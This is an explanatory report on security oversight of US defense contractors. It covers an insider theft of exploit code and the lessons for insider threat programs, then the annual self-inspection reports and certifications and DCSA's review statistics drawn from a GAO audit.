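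Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets on October 29, 2025, and Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison on February 24, 2026. He admitted costing his employer $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zero Day, journalist Kim Zetter's security news site, reported that the court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris on top of an earlier $1.3 million.

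In October 2024, the month Williams became general manager, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company started an internal investigation and had Williams oversee the investigator. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) reports these details from the Statement of Offense, a court document setting out the facts of the crime. The Justice Department's announcements do not mention Williams's role in the investigation.

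The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant gave the results to the FBI that November. In fact, Williams had copied the code from the company's networks in Washington and Sydney onto a portable hard drive. He then moved it to a personal computer and removed details that pointed to himself or the company. The secure network had no connection to the internet, which helped against outside hackers but did not stop an executive from copying code onto a drive.

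Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* follows the case through later court filings. In February 2025, Williams suspended a Trenchant developer in a video call, supposedly for working for another firm. The company later fired the developer, who learned from colleagues that it suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to those for Chrome. Prosecutors said Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's conduct.

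Williams signed a contract for the eighth component in June 2025. On July 2, he told FBI agents how an insider would probably steal the code, describing the method he had used. He confessed on August 6, when agents showed him the contracts and payment records.

So Williams had authority over the inquiry into his own thefts. He also had "super user" access, which let him see all activity, logs and data on the secure network. Someone with that access can learn what the monitoring detects just by reading the logs. It would be safer to send the logs to a system that super users cannot open, and to have someone outside their chain of command review them.

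The inquiry needed similar separation because Williams could reach the stolen code and so belonged on the list of suspects, however much the company trusted him. L3Harris could have put someone from outside Trenchant in charge. A company without a parent could use its board or an outside law firm. An insider threat plan should name a substitute for every official in it, including the senior management official, in case one of them becomes a suspect. Section 117.7 does not require this. It has the senior management official appoint the insider threat official, who would have to investigate their own boss if the senior management official became a suspect. Employees can also report security concerns to federal hotlines, which contractors must tell them about.

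It's less clear that ordinary warning signs would have exposed Williams. Prosecutors said he spent about $1.3 million on luxuries, including more than $718,000 on vacations. But he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period, so expensive vacations might not have looked strange to a colleague.

The case also doesn't clearly show that an insider threat program under the NISPOM failed. The rule defines insiders as cleared personnel, and a foreign national can normally receive only a limited access authorization, at the Confidential or Secret level. Neither the Justice Department's announcements nor Zero Day's accounts establish whether Williams had one. His lawyer told the court that the tools were unclassified commercial products. But the conflict of interest would have been just as serious if Williams had been a US citizen stealing classified files.

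### Do these programs catch insiders?

The usual argument for the programs is that insiders show warning signs before they act. Federal News Network's *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks* quotes the National Counterintelligence and Security Center as saying that "most insider threats exhibit risky behavior" before they do harm. This is a premise, not an evaluation of the programs, and even if it is true, it leaves out how many harmless employees behave the same way.

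That number matters a lot because thieves are rare. Imagine a company with 10,000 cleared employees, one of whom is stealing. Its software has a 90% chance of flagging the thief in a given year and a 1% chance of flagging each innocent employee. It will flag about 100 innocent people, so the chance that any flagged person is the thief is under 1%. If the company waits for a second, independent signal with the same error rates, that chance rises to about 45%.

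| Rule for opening a case | Chance of catching the thief | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 90% | About 100 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signals | 81% | About 1 | 45% |

This is the best argument for the duty to integrate information, although these figures are invented and real signals are rarely independent. People who have just resigned often work late to finish projects and copy files for whoever takes over, so one innocent cause can produce two or three signals at once. Requiring two signals also makes the thief more likely to escape detection.

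In December 2016, DCSA began checking during its security reviews whether insider threat programs meet the minimum requirements. It has also been developing a way to judge how mature a program is in five areas: management, awareness training, access to information, monitoring, and the analysis of and response to what the company finds. The agency would then learn more than whether a company has an official and a plan. But neither check measures how many insiders the programs catch, and a company with a mature program could still miss its only spy.

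A true catch rate may be impossible to calculate, because nobody can count the insiders who were never caught. Convictions are also a biased sample, because a program that persuades an unhappy employee not to steal leaves no court record. In the Williams case, the FBI raised the alert about two and a half years after the first contact with the Russian buyer, and the company's own inquiry then missed him. That is a bad result, but one case is weak evidence about thousands of other contractors.

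Contractors may also lack information that the government has. LaToya Coleman, an industry member of the advisory committee, complained in March 2026 that a policy on sharing insider threat information had been in development for more than three years. Lisa Perez of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence replied that officials had agreed on the wording and that the policy was close to being signed, according to the ISOO minutes.

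### Privacy and employee trust

The adjudicative guidelines cover employees' debts, drinking, mental health and sex lives. An employer that collects this information for security also decides who gets promoted, so employees may reasonably worry that it will use the information in those decisions too. If they expect a request for counseling to end up in a file, some will not ask, and the program will lose the early warning it depends on. Williams told the court that he had been anxious and depressed but had not sought help, and his wife wrote that he had ignored her suggestions to step back from work. There is no evidence that fear of a report was the reason he did not seek help.

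Defenders of the programs can cite the training on privacy law, the ban on reporting rumors, and the fact that the government rather than the employer decides whether someone keeps a clearance. Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, told the advisory committee that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That figure is only modestly reassuring, since most of those people were presumably never the subject of an insider threat report.

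Russell-Hunter's office also reviews the government's written reasons for proposing to deny or revoke a contractor employee's clearance. In one year it rejected 90 of 1,024, or about 9%, because they contained factual or legal errors. This review helps employees, but an employer can still fire someone without waiting for a clearance decision.

Under *Becker v. Philco*, a 1967 appeals court decision that the regulation cites, a contractor may not be liable for defamation over a report the government requires, even if the report turns out to be wrong. Without this protection, companies might stay silent for fear of being sued. But the protection also leaves an employee harmed by a mistaken report with less recourse against the employer.

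Extending monitoring beyond classified networks raises a further dispute about privacy. The Federal News Network commentary recommends monitoring unclassified networks too, and says the aim is to find risky behavior, not to track how people spend their time. That describes the aim fairly, but the same software can do both. People also use ordinary work email to write to doctors, lawyers and union representatives, which they would not do on a classified network.

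A company that extends its monitoring could log every search of a named employee's records and require two people to approve each one. The self-inspection can then check for misuse as well as missed threats, by picking ten searches at random and asking who approved each one and why.

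## Writing the report and signing the certification

After each yearly inspection, the company writes a detailed report, which it keeps, and then sends the government a short certification from the senior management official. The government therefore knows every year that an inspection took place, but it may not learn what the inspector found until its own staff next review the facility.

### The formal report

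According to the eCFR text, the report must describe the self-inspection, its findings and how the company resolved the problems. The rule sets no format or length. DCSA's *NISS Overview* (2020), a guide to the electronic system where contractors file the certification, says the report should also cover the inspection methods. Later readers will probably find that part the most useful, because "inspected six safes" could mean a glance at the doors or a check of every combination record.

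The findings log in DCSA's handbook can supply much of the report's content. Each entry has a type, a status, the number of the checklist question, the finding and the resolution. The log has no separate space for a due date or the person responsible, so the inspector should write both into the resolution.

The contractor must keep the report until DCSA completes its next security review. GAO's counts of facilities and yearly reviews imply an average of about 2.7 years between reviews, so many companies will have two or three reports on file when the reviewers arrive, and the reviewers can check whether the same finding recurs. After the review, the company may discard the reports. A careful official would keep them longer, since prosecutors generally have five years to charge someone with a false statement and some civil fraud suits can be filed up to ten years later. The report is also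 the official's best evidence that they acted in good faith.

There are decent reasons to leave the reports with the contractors. A central collection of current weaknesses at every cleared site would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and DCSA would need staff to read it all. But DCSA cannot tell from a certification how many problems the inspector found, if any. It also generally gives notice of a review, so a company that never wrote a report has time to write one. DCSA could prevent this without collecting the reports by having each company file a cryptographic hash of its report with the certification. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the report, and it would no longer match if anyone changed the report.

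The company must finish the report and brief senior management before it files the certification, according to the DCSA guide. The guide lists filing among the duties of a facility's security staff and notes that key management personnel have only limited functions in the system. The person who files the certification may therefore be the facility security officer, although the rule requires the senior management official to certify in writing. The official should sign and date a copy of the exact text and keep it with the report, so that nobody can later dispute who certified what.

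### The four statements

Each year the senior management official certifies that:

- the company has conducted a self-inspection
- the other key management personnel have received a briefing on the results
- the company has taken appropriate corrective actions
- management fully supports the facility's security program

To sign the first statement with confidence, the official should ask for the dates, the inspectors' names, the completed checklists, and the lists of interviews and sampled documents. Asking for proof of three "Yes" answers also helps. If the facility security officer filled in the whole checklist from memory, the exercise seems to lack the depth that the rule demands and so wouldn't count as a self-inspection. But without a definition of "depth," the statement would be hard to prove false.

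The evidence for the briefing is its date, a list of who attended and the material they saw, including the open findings and the cost of fixing them. A five-minute briefing at the end of a board meeting would probably satisfy the wording of the rule. The rule makes no exception for owners or directors whom the company has excluded from classified information, so they also need a briefing, with the classified details removed. A small firm with only one person on its list of key management personnel has nobody else to brief. The older wording referred to "senior management." The current wording is easier to check because DCSA has the list of key management personnel and can ask each person on it what they heard.

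Before signing the third statement, on corrective actions, the official should see proof of each repair, such as a new list of account holders, rather than the word "Closed" in a log. The official should also ask why each problem arose. For example, if an inspector finds that a former employee still knows a safe's combination, the company can change the combination and close the finding. But if human resources still doesn't tell the security office when people leave, the same problem will happen at another safe. A poor inspection makes this statement easier to sign because it finds fewer problems to correct.

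Management support is the vaguest of the four points in the certification. To judge it, an official could look at which security requests management refused in the past year, how long repairs waited for money, and how many hours a week the facility security officer has for security. Managers at a badly run facility may sincerely support security and still give the officer three other jobs. Under the rule, the official certifies that management supports the program "in the manner as described in the certification," which suggests that the certification should describe the support. A company could write, for example, that management approved $40,000 for new alarms, which DCSA could check.

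None of the four is a claim that the facility is secure or complies with the regulation. An official can truthfully sign all of them even if the facility breaks rules that the inspector missed. The regulation separately makes the official responsible for ensuring that the company's security controls meet its requirements, but the official does not have to certify that they do.

The certification's limited scope has some merit. Nobody can know that several hundred employees follow every rule, so requiring a sworn statement of full compliance might deter careful officials more than careless ones. But a customer or a member of Congress who hears that a company has "certified its security" is likely to assume that the official certified much more than they did.

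### The older letter

The Defense Security Service's old template, *Self-Inspection Certification*, had the senior management official give the dates of the inspection and certify that the information in an attached checklist was "true and correct to the best of my knowledge." The official also acknowledged that making a willful false statement to the government, or concealing a material fact, is a felony under Title 18, section 1001 of the US Code.

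The attachment made this promise much more specific. The Defense Security Service's checklist of October 2009 had 110 questions in 22 sections, and many of them called for facts rather than a "Yes." The company had to state how many classified documents it held at each level, name the people who had hand-carried classified material, and list any cleared employees it had fired. It had to give details of every loss or suspected compromise, including cases it had not reported to the agency. Another question covered computers that processed classified information without approval. The agency could compare many of the answers with its own records, and a false answer about a loss would be much easier to prove than a false claim of "full support."

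The newer certification also covers fixing problems and telling other managers, which the old letter did not. An official could have truthfully signed that letter with a checklist full of unrepaired problems. The 2009 checklist also had no section on insider threat programs, which contractors did not yet have to run. The current text drops the phrase "to the best of my knowledge," though an honest mistake is still not a crime.

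| | Older letter | Current certification |
|---|---|---|
| What the official vouches for | The answers in the checklist | The inspection, briefing, repairs and management support |
| What the government receives | The letter, the checklist and the inspectors' names | The certification |
| Unfixed problems | Visible if the checklist is honest | Visible only if the official volunteers them or DCSA reads the report |
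| Warning about false statements | In the letter | Not in the regulation's text |

This compares two texts and may not reflect what most companies did. The old manual's paragraph on self-inspections, quoted in the 2013 edition of DCSA's handbook, did not require certification, so the letter may have been optional. An agency could in principle use both texts, with an official vouching for a list of checkable facts and also for the repairs.

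### A worked example

Suppose a company of 150 people makes radar components, stores Secret documents and runs one classified network. Its facility security officer inspects the site in October and records 12 findings. By November 20, when the chief executive is due to sign the certification as senior management official, staff have fixed nine.

| Finding | Position on November 20 | Separate report to DCSA |
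|---|---|---|
| The alarm fails in one test out of five in a room where documents stay out overnight | Open until January 15. Staff lock the documents in safes every night | Yes, a change in the ability to safeguard material |
| Six employees are overdue for training on marking documents | Open until December 8. The company has suspended their authority to mark | No |
| Five network users have administrator rights they don't need | Open until January 31, when new software arrives. A reviewer reads their logs weekly | No, unless the logs show misuse |
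| An engineer emailed a Secret figure over the ordinary network | Fixed. Staff removed the copies and retrained the engineer | Yes, if an inquiry confirms a suspected compromise |
| A stranger abroad asked an engineer about the radar's range, and nobody reported it | Fixed. The engineer has had a new briefing | Yes, a suspicious contact |
| A new vice president with influence over classified work is missing from the list of key management personnel | Fixed in the company's own records | Yes, a change in key management personnel |
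| Six routine lapses, such as missing end-of-day check sheets | Fixed | No |

The chief executive can sign the first statement after checking the evidence, but should have the new vice president briefed before signing the second. The facility security officer briefed the key management personnel on November 12 but used the old list, which did not include the vice president.

Whether she can sign the third statement depends on what "appropriate corrective actions have been taken" means. On a strict reading, the company must have finished every repair, so she would have to wait until January 31. On a looser reading, she can sign earlier if interim measures control the risk until the permanent repair is ready. The rule doesn't settle the question, but the looser reading makes more sense because the certification is due every year and some repairs take months. The strict reading would also reward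 companies for not finding problems that are slow or expensive to fix.

Suspending the six employees' authority removes the risk that they will mark documents wrongly. Reading logs once a week is a much weaker safeguard, because a user could misuse administrator rights on Monday and nobody would notice until Friday. The chief executive should ask whether any of the five users could give up their administrator rights now. She should also confirm that the alarm is funded, because she could not credibly certify full management support after refusing to pay for it.

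She can then sign and send an explanation: "Nine of 12 findings are closed. Three remain open, with interim measures in place and completion dates of December 8, January 15 and January 31." The 2020 guide describes a messaging function for sending files to a company's DCSA representative. The explanation makes it hard to claim later that she hid the open findings, and it gives DCSA three dates to check. She should not sign if the interim measures exist only in the report, or if the same alarm finding has appeared with a new completion date three years in a row.

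The contractor cannot hold the separate reports until the certification, and it must report a problem even if it has already fixed it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, the contractor had to start a preliminary inquiry into the email immediately and, if that inquiry confirms a suspected compromise, must send DCSA an initial and a final report. The final report must name the person mainly responsible, list any earlier incidents that person was responsible for, and give reasons for the conclusion. If the chief executive signs the certification without making sure that someone has handled this, the third statement becomes doubtful too, because reporting was one of the appropriate actions.

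A cleared defense contractor must immediately report any intrusion into its classified network. The report must describe the technique used and include a sample of any malicious software the contractor has isolated.

### What the signer risks

The senior management official is accountable for the security program and cannot delegate that responsibility. Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*, a law firm's commentary, describes this as a real change, because the official could hand the responsibility to another employee before the manual became a regulation. The firm also reported that DCSA was signaling that it would hold these officials accountable. Section 117.7 does not set a fine for an official who fails, but a company cannot keep its facility clearance unless its senior management official keeps a personal one. An official who deliberately lies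 to the government could lose that personal clearance, since personal conduct is one of the criteria for holding it.

A lie could also be a crime under Section 1001, which covers materially false statements made knowingly and willfully in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, whether or not the form carries a warning. The warning in the older letter may still have helped prosecutors prove willfulness, because the Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that "willfully" means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An official who signed knowing that no inspection had taken place could have committed this crime, but one who believed a facility security officer's false assurance that all 12 findings were fixed would not have. It would be much harder to prosecute an official for calling a repair "appropriate" or management's support "full."

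The known prosecutions in this field mostly involve very simple facts. Michael Johnson, a background investigator for DCSA through the contractor CACI, pleaded guilty to making a false statement after falsifying his work. He faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the Justice Department. Another CACI investigator, Nousheen Qureshi, agreed in 2025 to plead guilty to the same offense after lying about interviews, some of them for the clearances of defense contractors' employees (Bloomberg Law, *Background Investigator for DHS, DOD Admits to Faking Interviews*, 2025). *27 and Counting*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports 27 convictions for falsified background investigations in ten years.

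These cases show that the government does prosecute people for false paperwork about security clearances, but they are weak evidence that it would prosecute company executives. An agency can check whether an interview happened by calling the witness, but few outsiders could say how thoroughly a company inspected itself three years ago.

The False Claims Act covers more conduct than the criminal law because it also applies to reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. A private person can bring the suit and keep part of the money. The facility security officer, who has read the report and knows what the official was told, would be well placed to do so.

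The closest case involves uncleared staff rather than a certification. In 2015, NetCracker Technology agreed to pay $11.4 million and Computer Sciences Corporation $1.35 million to settle allegations about a contract for software to manage the Defense Department's telecommunications network, according to the Justice Department's *NetCracker Technology Corp. and Computer Sciences Corp. Agree to Settle*. NetCracker, the subcontractor, allegedly used uncleared employees from 2008 through 2013 despite knowing that the contract required clearances. The Justice Department alleged that Computer Sciences recklessly submitted false claims as a result. The whistleblower alleged in the complaint that some of the work was done in Moscow, the Center for Public Integrity reported. Both companies denied the accusations.

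A suit over a self-inspection certification would be harder to win. NetCracker's contract required cleared staff, so the link between the alleged violation and the invoices was direct. The certification goes to DCSA, while a different office usually pays the bills. A whistleblower could argue that classified contracts require compliance with the NISPOM and that the company would have lost its clearance, and so the work, if it had told the truth. The company could reply that the false statement made no difference to payment, especially if the government had known about the weaknesses and kept paying. (Several settlements under the Act concern cybersecurity for unclassified defense information.)

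Three web searches, including one for the NetCracker case by name, found no prosecution or False Claims Act case over a self-inspection certification. This limited search did not cover court dockets, decisions in clearance appeals or the Justice Department's archive, and a settlement or an administrative penalty might never have become public. Such cases may therefore exist, but the search provides no basis for assuming that officials often face punishment for a false certification.

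For the company, losing its facility clearance is probably the more immediate danger. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company whose clearance DCSA has invalidated cannot bid on or win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing work only if the government customer agrees. DCSA can revoke the clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, or unable to comply with the rules. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A false certification could count against the company even without a leak, because a cleared company must have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings.

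This threat can also discourage candor. The chief executive in the example tells DCSA about three open findings that the agency might not otherwise discover for years, and she cannot be sure how it will react. An executive who keeps quiet avoids that risk for now. Section 117.7 gives no credit or protection to a company that discloses open findings with its certification, so her choice depends heavily on how DCSA treats companies that do.

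## How the government checks certified facilities and what it finds

In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025), DCSA issued ratings in 4,652 reviews. More than 99% were satisfactory or better, and only 41 facilities were rated lower. Yet the third most common deficiency was in the self-inspection. Unless very few companies had that deficiency, most of those that did must have passed anyway. So a satisfactory rating is weak evidence that a company inspected itself well.

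### What happens in a review

An industrial security representative, DCSA's main kind of inspector, usually carries out the review, and a computer specialist joins if the facility runs classified systems. According to GAO, one representative can review a small facility in a day if it stores nothing classified. A large site may need a team and more time. Some reviews are done remotely.

Inspectors can start with the self-inspection reports on file. They can check whether the company made the repairs it recorded and whether it had already listed the problems they find. A report that lists no problems can count against the company. One DCSA employee told GAO that everyone in the room had seen self-inspections that were obviously "pencil whipped," meaning that someone filled in the form without doing the inspection. The employee said that a facility of that size and complexity must have had some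 problems.

At the end of an inspection, the inspectors rate how well the company protects classified information as superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. The rating affects how long the company has to fix the weaknesses they found. If the weaknesses are serious enough, DCSA can revoke the facility clearance or invalidate it until the company corrects them.

### Two readings of the 99%

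The favorable reading is that most cleared companies run sound programs. They have a strong reason to, since they could otherwise lose their clearances. They also seem to fix most problems fairly quickly. Of the weaknesses still open in September 2025, 78% had been open for 90 days or less.

The unfavorable reading is that the reviews are lenient or shallow. Companies get notice and can tidy up, and an inspector with one day at a site can't test much. Failing a company also hurts the government office waiting for its work, so DCSA has a reason to set a deadline for fixing problems instead of giving a failing grade. A member of DCSA's regional staff told GAO that among facilities assigned to the agency's remote oversight center, "every one of them" was "a mess." That is one person's remark and probably an exaggeration, but it's hard to reconcile with a failure rate below 1% unless the standard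 for passing is low.

Standards may also vary by region. According to ISOO's minutes of the March 2026 advisory committee meeting, DCSA acknowledged industry's list of regional inconsistencies. The agency said it wanted a consistent process but would allow different outcomes where the risks differed. The minutes do not specify whether the list covered ratings.

I think both readings are partly right. The rating probably identifies facilities where protection has broken down, but is much less useful for telling a careful program from a thin one. The split between satisfactory, commendable and superior would be more informative than the 99%. A better test would be to send a second team, unannounced, to a random sample of facilities that had just passed.

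### What GAO's audit counted

GAO's audit, published in April 2026, is the best outside look at these reviews. GAO examined DCSA's records and interviewed officials from DCSA, the military departments and the National Archives, along with industry members of the advisory committee. In April and May 2025, it held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, about 24% of that workforce. It chose the inspectors and specialists at random from more and less experienced staff, and it invited all the managers. GAO did not reinspect any facilities, so the audit can't show how much DCSA's reviews miss.

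The audit distinguishes security violations from vulnerabilities. A failure to follow the rules is a security violation if it could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. GAO counted 815 violations that were open at some point in fiscal year 2025, or about one for every 15 facilities. Nearly 60% were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. By September 2025, DCSA had closed 576 of the 815, after an average of about 67 days.

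Contractors reported most of the violations themselves. This is decent evidence that many of them disclose embarrassing incidents, at least when colleagues already know or the government might find out anyway. It is weaker evidence that self-inspections work, because violations may come to light in other ways. If an engineer emails a figure classified Secret over an unclassified network, the company may report it the same afternoon, months before its next self-inspection. The count also leaves out violations that companies missed or hid.

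A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit to reach classified information, whether or not anyone has. DCSA had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record in September 2025.

| Category | Open vulnerabilities | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 231 | Companies' reviews of their own security, written procedures, insider threat programs |
| Training and briefings | 204 | Initial, refresher and insider threat training |
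| Access to classified information | 162 | Need to know, access records, nondisclosure agreements |
| Reporting | 137 | Adverse information and suspicious contacts |
| Computer security | 111 | Monitoring and plans for data spills |
| Everything else | 187 | Safeguarding, international work, subcontracting and seven other areas |

Dividing 1,032 by the year's 4,634 completed reviews would understate how many vulnerabilities inspectors find per review, because 1,032 is the number open on one date and leaves out those that companies had already fixed. The ages of the open vulnerabilities allow a better guess. About 310 were no more than 30 days old, and another 328 were between 31 and 60 days old. If those two months were typical, inspectors find at least 3,700 to 4,000 a year, or a little under one per review. The true number is higher, since companies must have fixed some within the first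 few weeks.

A self-inspection should catch most of these weaknesses. For example, an officer can find overdue training by reading a list of dates. When DCSA's inspectors find overdue training, the company may have missed it in its last self-inspection, found it but not fixed it, or let the training lapse afterward. GAO's figures do not distinguish between these cases, and only the first two would suggest a problem with the self-inspection or the certification.

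### How many facilities get a visit

Defense Department policy sets a baseline of one review every 12 months for facilities that may keep classified material or are under an arrangement to limit foreign ownership or influence, and every 18 months for all others. DCSA can move a review up or defer it based on risk, and it defers a great many.

GAO counted 4,634 reviews completed by DCSA in fiscal year 2025, 18 fewer than the number of rated reviews. That equals 37% of the about 12,500 cleared facilities, or one review per facility every 2.7 years if DCSA spread them evenly. The table repeats this calculation for earlier years with the same 12,500 figure, which dates from November 2024, so the older rows are approximate.

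| Fiscal year | Completed reviews | Share of 12,500 facilities | Implied years between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 0.4% | 255 |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 29% | 3.5 |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 38% | 2.7 |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 37% | 2.7 |

The pandemic explains most of the drop in 2021 and 2022, when DCSA replaced many of its reviews with remote monitoring. For about a year, the government relied almost entirely on that monitoring and on what companies said about themselves. Companies still had to inspect themselves every year, but one inspector told GAO that when inspectors returned, they discovered "a great amount of items that hadn't been completed," including software patches and updates. That account is discouraging, because 2021 is the closest the program has come to a year without inspectors. But contractors' staff were also working under pandemic conditions, so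 the year is not a fair test of self-inspection in normal times.

With an average of 2.7 years between reviews, some gaps can also be much longer. If DCSA picked facilities at random each year, about a quarter would go three years without a review and one in ten would go five.

DCSA chooses which facilities to review using a scoring tool called Safeguard, which combines 17 risk indicators for each facility. Field offices give priority to critical technologies, foreign ownership and the time since the last review. The agency's remote center, the National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, oversees about 5,000 facilities that keep no classified material on site. In June 2025 it had 11 government employees and 47 contract staff, and it handled about 100 remote reviews in fiscal year 2025. If no other office reviewed those 5,000 facilities, each would get a review about every 50 years,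 and the other 7,500 or so facilities would get one about every 20 months. Regional offices do review some of the 5,000, so the actual interval for those facilities is shorter.

DCSA planned to increase the center's remote reviews to between 800 and 1,200 in fiscal year 2026. That would be a large improvement, covering 16% to 24% of its facilities in a year. However, participants in eight of the 12 focus groups said that in-person visits were critical, and one said that 90% of problems were found on site.

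#### Why the published percentages differ

DCSA told its superiors in 2023 that it had the resources to oversee only 25–30% of the cleared industrial base. According to an agency report, it completed around a third of the reviews required in fiscal year 2023. A June 2023 staffing assessment put its coverage at 40%. GAO reports all three figures without reconciling them.

They may differ mainly in what they count. DCSA was responsible for reviewing 9,611 facilities in fiscal year 2023, and its 3,618 reviews come to 38% of those but 29% of all 12,500. GAO's summary of the audit states that DCSA conducts less than 40% of its required inspections, which fits the 2023 numbers. If the same number of reviews fell due in 2025, the share completed would have risen to about 48%. The shortfall may therefore be smaller than the headline suggests, though DCSA would still have missed more than half of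 its required reviews.

#### More inspectors or a longer interval

In 2023, DCSA's preferred solution was to hire more staff. Its largest proposal would have added 436 people, including 230 industrial security representatives and 164 computer specialists, to an industrial security workforce of 394. By September 2025, the Under Secretary of Defense's office had not adopted any of the agency's options. Officials in that office told GAO that the proposal lacked data and did not tie the money closely enough to policy requirements. The workforce did grow to 479 in fiscal year 2025, but more than half of the new positions were at headquarters, partly to support a separate duty to vet companies.

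The department may change the requirement instead. It agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, and in August 2026 it sent plans to carry them out, which include setting new risk-based timelines for reviews and dealing with the staff shortage by the end of September 2027. As of that update, GAO still listed all four as open.

New timelines could be sensible, because a five-person firm with no classified material on site may not need a visit every 18 months. But they could also clear the backlog without any additional inspections. If every facility were due for a review only once in three years, about 4,170 reviews would fall due each year, fewer than the 4,634 completed in fiscal year 2025. The government would be relying more on self-inspections, so their quality is important.

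### What delayed reviews suggest about self-inspection

DCSA officials told GAO that they have found 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is delayed. I take this to mean 1.5 to 2.5 times as many, the more cautious reading.

A delayed government review does not suspend the self-inspection requirement, so a company that waits an extra year should have inspected itself in the meantime, fixed what it found and certified that it had done so. If self-inspections caught what DCSA's inspectors catch, the inspectors would find only problems that had arisen since the latest self-inspection, however long their review had been delayed.

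As a simple model, suppose a government review clears every problem at a facility, *a* new problems then arise each year, and each yearly self-inspection finds and fixes a share *c* of the problems present. Inspectors who return after one year, just before the self-inspection, find *a* problems. If they instead return after two years, again just before the self-inspection, they find *a* new problems plus the *a*(1 − *c*) that the company failed to fix, which is 2 − *c* times as many as after one year.

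| Share of problems each self-inspection clears | Problems found if the review is one year late | If it is two years late |
|---|---|---|
| All | The same number | The same number |
| Three quarters | 1.25 times as many | 1.3 times as many |
| Half | 1.5 times as many | 1.75 times as many |
| None | 2 times as many | 3 times as many |

On this model, the bottom of DCSA's range means self-inspections clear about half of what inspectors would find. The model allows no ratio above 2, even if every self-inspection is worthless. So if the top of the range is accurate, problems must arise faster the longer a facility goes without a visit. That could happen if a good security officer leaves and nobody outside the company notices. One focus group participant described a "really great security program" that had "absolutely tanked" within a year because of staff changes.

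There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. GAO gives the range but not the data behind it, such as how many facilities DCSA compared or over what years. The range comes from DCSA, which was asking for more inspectors, although that does not make it wrong. Facilities with late reviews also differ from the rest, because DCSA tends to delay reviews of facilities that handle less sensitive work. These facilities may have part-time security officers who would have made more mistakes even with timely reviews.

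Companies may also fix problems because they expect an inspector to visit. If so, problems would grow during a long gap between reviews, even at a company whose self-inspections are fairly good in review years. Self-inspection would work best when the company believes somebody will check it, and would get worse as the checks became rarer.

The figure also can't prove that self-inspections are useless. That would require a comparison with similar facilities that don't inspect themselves, and the rule allows no such facilities. Without self-inspections, the number of problems might rise much faster than it does now.

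### Do companies find what inspectors find?

DCSA's regional staff are best placed to judge self-inspections because they see both the company's report and the facility. In six of the 12 focus groups, participants told GAO that an inadequate or incomplete self-inspection generally meant they would find security problems. They blamed both inexperienced officers and people who filled in the form without inspecting. One said that a proper self-inspection "would have caught" the problems that inspectors later found. Participants were criticizing how companies carry out self-inspections, but their comments also imply that the method can work.

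Six groups also said many insider threat programs were ineffective. Some companies had the documents but no plan to put them into practice. At one firm of five people, the staff described their program as "we look at each other and that's it." Such a program would leave an inspector very little to check, although five colleagues who share a room may well notice a change in one another.

The "six of 12" figure is imprecise. GAO counted a theme for a group if at least one participant raised it, so as few as six of the 80 people may have complained about self-inspections. But GAO treats its counts as minimums because some groups may never have discussed the subject. People also remember outrageous cases better than routine, competent ones. Inspectors in at least half of the groups were familiar with careless self-inspections, but the focus groups don't show how common they are.

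GAO's audit does not directly compare each company's own findings with the government's. DCSA would have trouble making that comparison from its own records, because the contractors keep the self-inspection reports and the agency's electronic system can't identify trends over time. The last part of a replacement system, which is due to take over the compliance data, should arrive in fiscal year 2028.

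The comparison would be simple. Suppose that DCSA's inspectors had visited the radar company in the same week in October that its officer recorded 12 findings. Working without the officer's list, they found 10 problems, six of which were also on it. The company would then have caught 60% of the problems the inspectors found. If that rate held for all the problems at the site, its 12 findings would imply a total of about 20. The two lists together contain 16 different problems, so both the company and the inspectors would have missed about four.

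Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. It assumes that the two searches are independent. Here they wouldn't be, because both sides will spot an unlocked safe and both may miss a forged access record, so the 60% would probably be too high. If the inspectors came a year later, the company might also have fixed most of its 12 findings, and the two lists would then barely overlap even if the self-inspection had been excellent.

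DCSA could run this test at a few hundred randomly chosen facilities by having its inspectors write down their findings before they open the company's report. The Information Security Oversight Office could do the same with federal agencies, which inspect their own handling of classified information under the parallel rule. Both could then estimate, with a margin of error, what share of problems self-inspections catch.

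## Self-scored cybersecurity for unclassified defense information

Many cleared contractors and a great many companies with no clearance hold sensitive unclassified information. The Defense Department has these companies score their own cybersecurity and report the result, with far less inspection than DCSA gives to classified work. When someone does check a company, comparing the resulting score with the company's own shows how far off the company was.

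The rules mostly protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). The Department of War defines this as information that the government, or a company on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The drawings for a radar's housing might be CUI even if the radar's range is Secret. A less sensitive category, federal contract information, covers most other contract material that the government doesn't intend to publish.

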